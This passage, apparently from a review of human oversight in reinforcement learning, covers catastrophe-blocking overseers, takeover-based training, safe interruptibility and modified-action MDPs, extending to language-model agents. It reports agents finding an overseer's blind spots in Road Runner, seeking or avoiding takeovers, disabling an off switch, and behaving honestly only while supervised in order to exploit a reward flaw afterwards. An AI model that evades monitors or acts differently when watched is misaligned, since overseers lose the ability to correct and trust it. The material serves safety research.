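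Penalties alone didn't prevent catastrophes, and agents that were punished but not blocked kept causing them at a low rate. In Pong, the cause appears to have been forgetting. An agent that avoids a mistake stops seeing examples of it, and further learning can erase what it knew. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. Agents stopped attempting catastrophic actions completely only when the researchers switched off both learning and random choice. A safe record late in training is therefore a poor reason to remove the supervisor while the agent is still learning.

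#### How Road Runner got past the Blocker

In Road Runner, an agent can earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level than by moving on to the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another way. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote. The Blocker's training data probably contained few examples like this, and the death rate rose almost as high as it was without oversight.

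Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting errors in the Blocker's 20,000 training labels and retrained it. Deaths fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight, but that is still about 100 deaths per million frames. Training had in effect taught the agent to look for the Blocker's mistakes, because it could earn more reward by finding them.

#### The cost of waiting for mistakes

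The human time needed to train a Blocker is roughly

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time to judge one frame, $\rho$ is the number of frames watched per attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs. For Pong, $0.8 \times 166 \times 120$ seconds is about 4.4 hours.

The human labor required rises as the agent gets safer. Once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ was about 100,000. Collecting 120 examples from such an agent would take around 110 days of continuous watching. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a harder game, Montezuma's Revenge, would take at least a year, because an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from.

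### When takeovers pay

In Road Runner, the agent gained by getting past its overseer. An agent can also gain by provoking a takeover, which is why PVP doesn't simply reward the human's actions. If each step under human control earned +1 and every other step earned nothing, an agent that kept the human in control forever would get a discounted return of 100 with $\gamma = 0.99$, while one that drove perfectly by itself would get zero. In Peng and colleagues' preliminary experiment with this reward, the agent learned nothing useful, no matter how much help it received.

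An ordinary task reward can have the same effect, because the agent collects whatever reward the expert earns while driving. When Peng, Li and colleagues removed EGPO's limit on takeovers, the agent learned to head straight for the edge of the road, as HACO's agent did without its takeover penalty. It completed none of its test drives and averaged a reward of 38, compared with 388 for full EGPO. The full method penalizes takeovers, and the penalty rises when they exceed a target of 20 steps per drive. Q-OIL keeps its bonus for human actions in a separate critic for a similar reason.

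Penalizing the agent for takeovers creates the opposite incentive, to avoid them. In a driving simulator, the agent controls only steering and acceleration, so it can avoid takeovers mostly by driving better. An agent that could hide from its supervisor or disable the supervisor's controls could avoid takeovers without getting better at its task.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, asked how to keep an agent from learning to prevent or seek interruptions. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a human shuts the robot down and brings it inside. This lowers the expected reward for carrying in a box from 1 to 0.5, less than the reward for sorting, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though the human still wants the boxes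 from outside.

Their solution treats an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy instead of an event in the world. An agent is safely interruptible if, despite past interruptions, it eventually learns to behave as though it will never be interrupted again. Whether it does so depends on which next action its learning rule uses:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'), \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a_{\text{actual}}).$$

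Q-learning is off-policy and uses the best action available in the next state, even if a human forced the agent to do something else there. Sarsa is on-policy and uses the action that actually followed, so its values account for the reward lost to future interruptions.

Orseau and Armstrong prove the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa with a small example in which the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.5$. In the first state, the agent can earn 0.9 by staying or 1 by moving to a second state, where it can earn 1 again by moving back. A human interrupts at least half the time in the second state, and an interrupted step earns nothing. Staying in the first state is worth 1.8, while moving between the states is worth 2 without interruptions but less than 1.75 with them. Q-learning therefore learns to move, while Sarsa learns to stay where nobody will interrupt it. Replacing the forced action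 in Sarsa's target with one drawn from the agent's own policy fixes this.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the idea to several agents that learn together.

### What different algorithms learn from being overruled

Langlois and Everitt (2021) generalise this result in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They add a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$ to the standard model of states, actions and rewards. This is the probability that action $a$ is carried out in state $s$ when the agent's policy is $\pi$. The resulting model, which they call a modified-action Markov decision process, covers takeovers, blocks and broken motors, as well as supervisors who inspect the whole policy before deciding.

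Q-learning provably converges to the policy that would be best if the agent's actions were never modified. "Virtual" Sarsa, which samples the next action from the agent's own policy, converges to the same policy even though it is on-policy. "Empirical" Sarsa, which uses the action carried out, takes future modifications into account. So does any method that searches for the policy with the highest total reward, such as evolution strategies, which try many variants of a policy and keep those that score well.

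In one test, the agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and whether to do it honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, with a penalty of 3. Langlois and Everitt also used two small grid worlds from earlier safety research. One has an off switch that the agent can disable. In the other, drinking whisky earns a small reward but makes the agent's later moves erratic.

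| Algorithm | Supervised task | Disables off switch? | Drinks whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Attempts the exploit in reality and is caught | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Attempts the exploit in reality and is caught | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Stays in simulation and exploits the flaw there | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Behaves honestly in simulation, then exploits the flaw in reality | Yes | No |

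Evolution strategies got the most reward by deceiving the supervisor, and did so in all 100 training runs. The algorithm searched only for the policy that scored best with the supervisor present, and nothing in it refers to deception. Langlois and Everitt say Q-learning's failure is arguably preferable, because the agent is caught every time, which makes the flaw in the reward obvious.

The whisky result shows why the program should record the action actually taken during a takeover. Q-learning ignores the effect of drinking because the program records the erratic moves the agent made. If it recorded the moves the agent had intended, the erratic results would look like part of the world, and Q-learning would learn to avoid the bottle. For the drifting car, the program should record that the human steered −0.5 at 0.8 metres and the car moved to 0.6. If it recorded the agent's rejected +0.1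 with the same outcome, the critic would learn that steering right brings the car back to the left, giving the agent a reason to keep making the mistake that the human corrects.

### Do practical methods meet the assumptions?

HIL-SERL comes fairly close in its learning rule. It stores the action the robot carried out, uses the agent's own choice for the next action in its TD target, and neither rewards nor penalises takeovers. PVP also uses the agent's own next action, but its labels of +1 and −1 deliberately make takeovers affect what the agent learns. RLIF, HACO, EGPO and AGSA penalise takeovers.

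These methods have a different aim from Orseau and Armstrong's. A safely interruptible agent should not let interruptions affect what it learns, while RLIF's agent learns almost entirely from them. Ignoring interruptions during learning makes sense if the task reward is already correct, as Orseau and Armstrong assume, but much less sense if the agent relies on takeovers to find out what people want.

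Even HIL-SERL doesn't meet the other conditions. The convergence proofs for Q-learning assume a finite number of states, a separate table entry for every state and action, and training that tries every action in every state infinitely often. HIL-SERL uses a neural network with camera images instead of a table, and it trains for an hour or two.

Takeovers make the last condition especially hard to meet because they are meant to stop the agent from trying some actions. Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to have the agent sometimes ignore an interruption, but less often as training continues. Under one schedule that satisfies their theorem, the agent follows an interruption at step $t$ with probability $1 - c/\log t$, where $c$ is at most 1. With $c = 1$, the agent would still ignore about 7% of interruptions after a million steps. A smaller $c$ lowers that share but allows less exploration.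 Even one ignored takeover could be fatal if the agent is driving a car beside a cliff.

This gap may help explain why EGPO failed without a takeover penalty. The gate stopped the agent from leaving the road during training, so the critic had little evidence of what would happen if the agent did. Peng, Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent exploiting its guardian, although the theory might predict an agent that ignores takeovers, because EGPO stores the expert's actions and uses the agent's own next action in its targets. Missing experience is another possible cause, and their experiment doesn't separate the two.

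### One attentive person per agent

Peng and colleagues assume that someone is available and attentive throughout training. With PVP, 37,000 steps of simulated driving took about an hour. At that pace, supervising the million steps that TD3 received would take 27 hours. Learned gates can greatly reduce the attention required, but a gate that misses dangers raises $\kappa$, as a distracted person does.

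The task must also be slow enough for a person to react, and PVP can't teach tasks that people can't demonstrate. Blocking requires less skill. Saunders and colleagues' overseer didn't need to be good at the games, only to recognise an imminent catastrophe and know an action that would avert it. Blocking worked because they chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong is different because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames earlier, when an overseer may see nothing wrong.

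### Language-model agents

Agents built on language models now browse the web, operate phones and write software. Many of these tasks can be paused while a person thinks, so reaction time matters less than it does in driving. Even so, there appear to be few published examples of people training these agents by taking over step by step.

The closest example is *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes a ByteDance agent that operates computers through their graphical interfaces. Human annotators watch the agent and accept or override each proposed step, and the results become examples for supervised learning. A separate reinforcement-learning stage then trains the agent on tasks whose outcomes a program can check. This arrangement resembles HG-DAgger followed by ordinary reinforcement learning more than PVP or HIL-SERL. The reported benchmark scores reflect the whole training process,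 so they don't show how much the overrides helped.

*Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) splits the work of correcting a phone agent between people and a model. After a task fails, annotators replay the attempt, find the critical mistake, and supply the correct action with an explanation. During live attempts, a stronger "teacher" model takes over when the agent repeats itself, fails to carry out actions, or strays from the task. People can also control the phones directly, but they do this to handle problems such as expired logins.

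In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) collected live human takeovers in 400 web sessions containing more than 4,200 human and agent actions. They used the data to train models that predict when a user will step in, not to teach an agent the tasks. Training improved prediction accuracy by 61% to 63%, and users rated agents that used these predictions 36.8% more useful.

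Elsewhere, the supervisor is usually another model. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), a software agent starts a task and an expert model takes over at a random turn. Random takeovers cover many of the situations the agent gets itself into, but their timing doesn't indicate which action was bad, so a method like RLIF couldn't learn from it. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) alternates between agent and teacher during each task. A 4-billion-parameter agent trained this way outperformed representative software agents with 8 billion parameters.

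*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) questions whether step-by-step supervision suits these tasks. A wrong edit to a program may look reasonable until a test fails much later. The teacher model therefore reviews the complete attempt before correcting a mistake, and the agent continues from the correction. This helps when someone can rerun the task, but the correction comes too late if the agent has already sent an email or made a payment.

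*Learning When and How to Intervene* (2026) uses hindsight to train a "sentinel" that, much like Saunders and colleagues' Blocker, judges a coding agent's proposed actions before they run. The labels for its 6,923 examples draw on what happened later in each task, but the sentinel sees only the task so far and the proposed action. Some imperfect actions are labeled "allow" because the agent was already recovering from its mistake. An agent trained against such a sentinel would have the same opportunity as the Road Runner agent to find actions that the sentinel misjudges.
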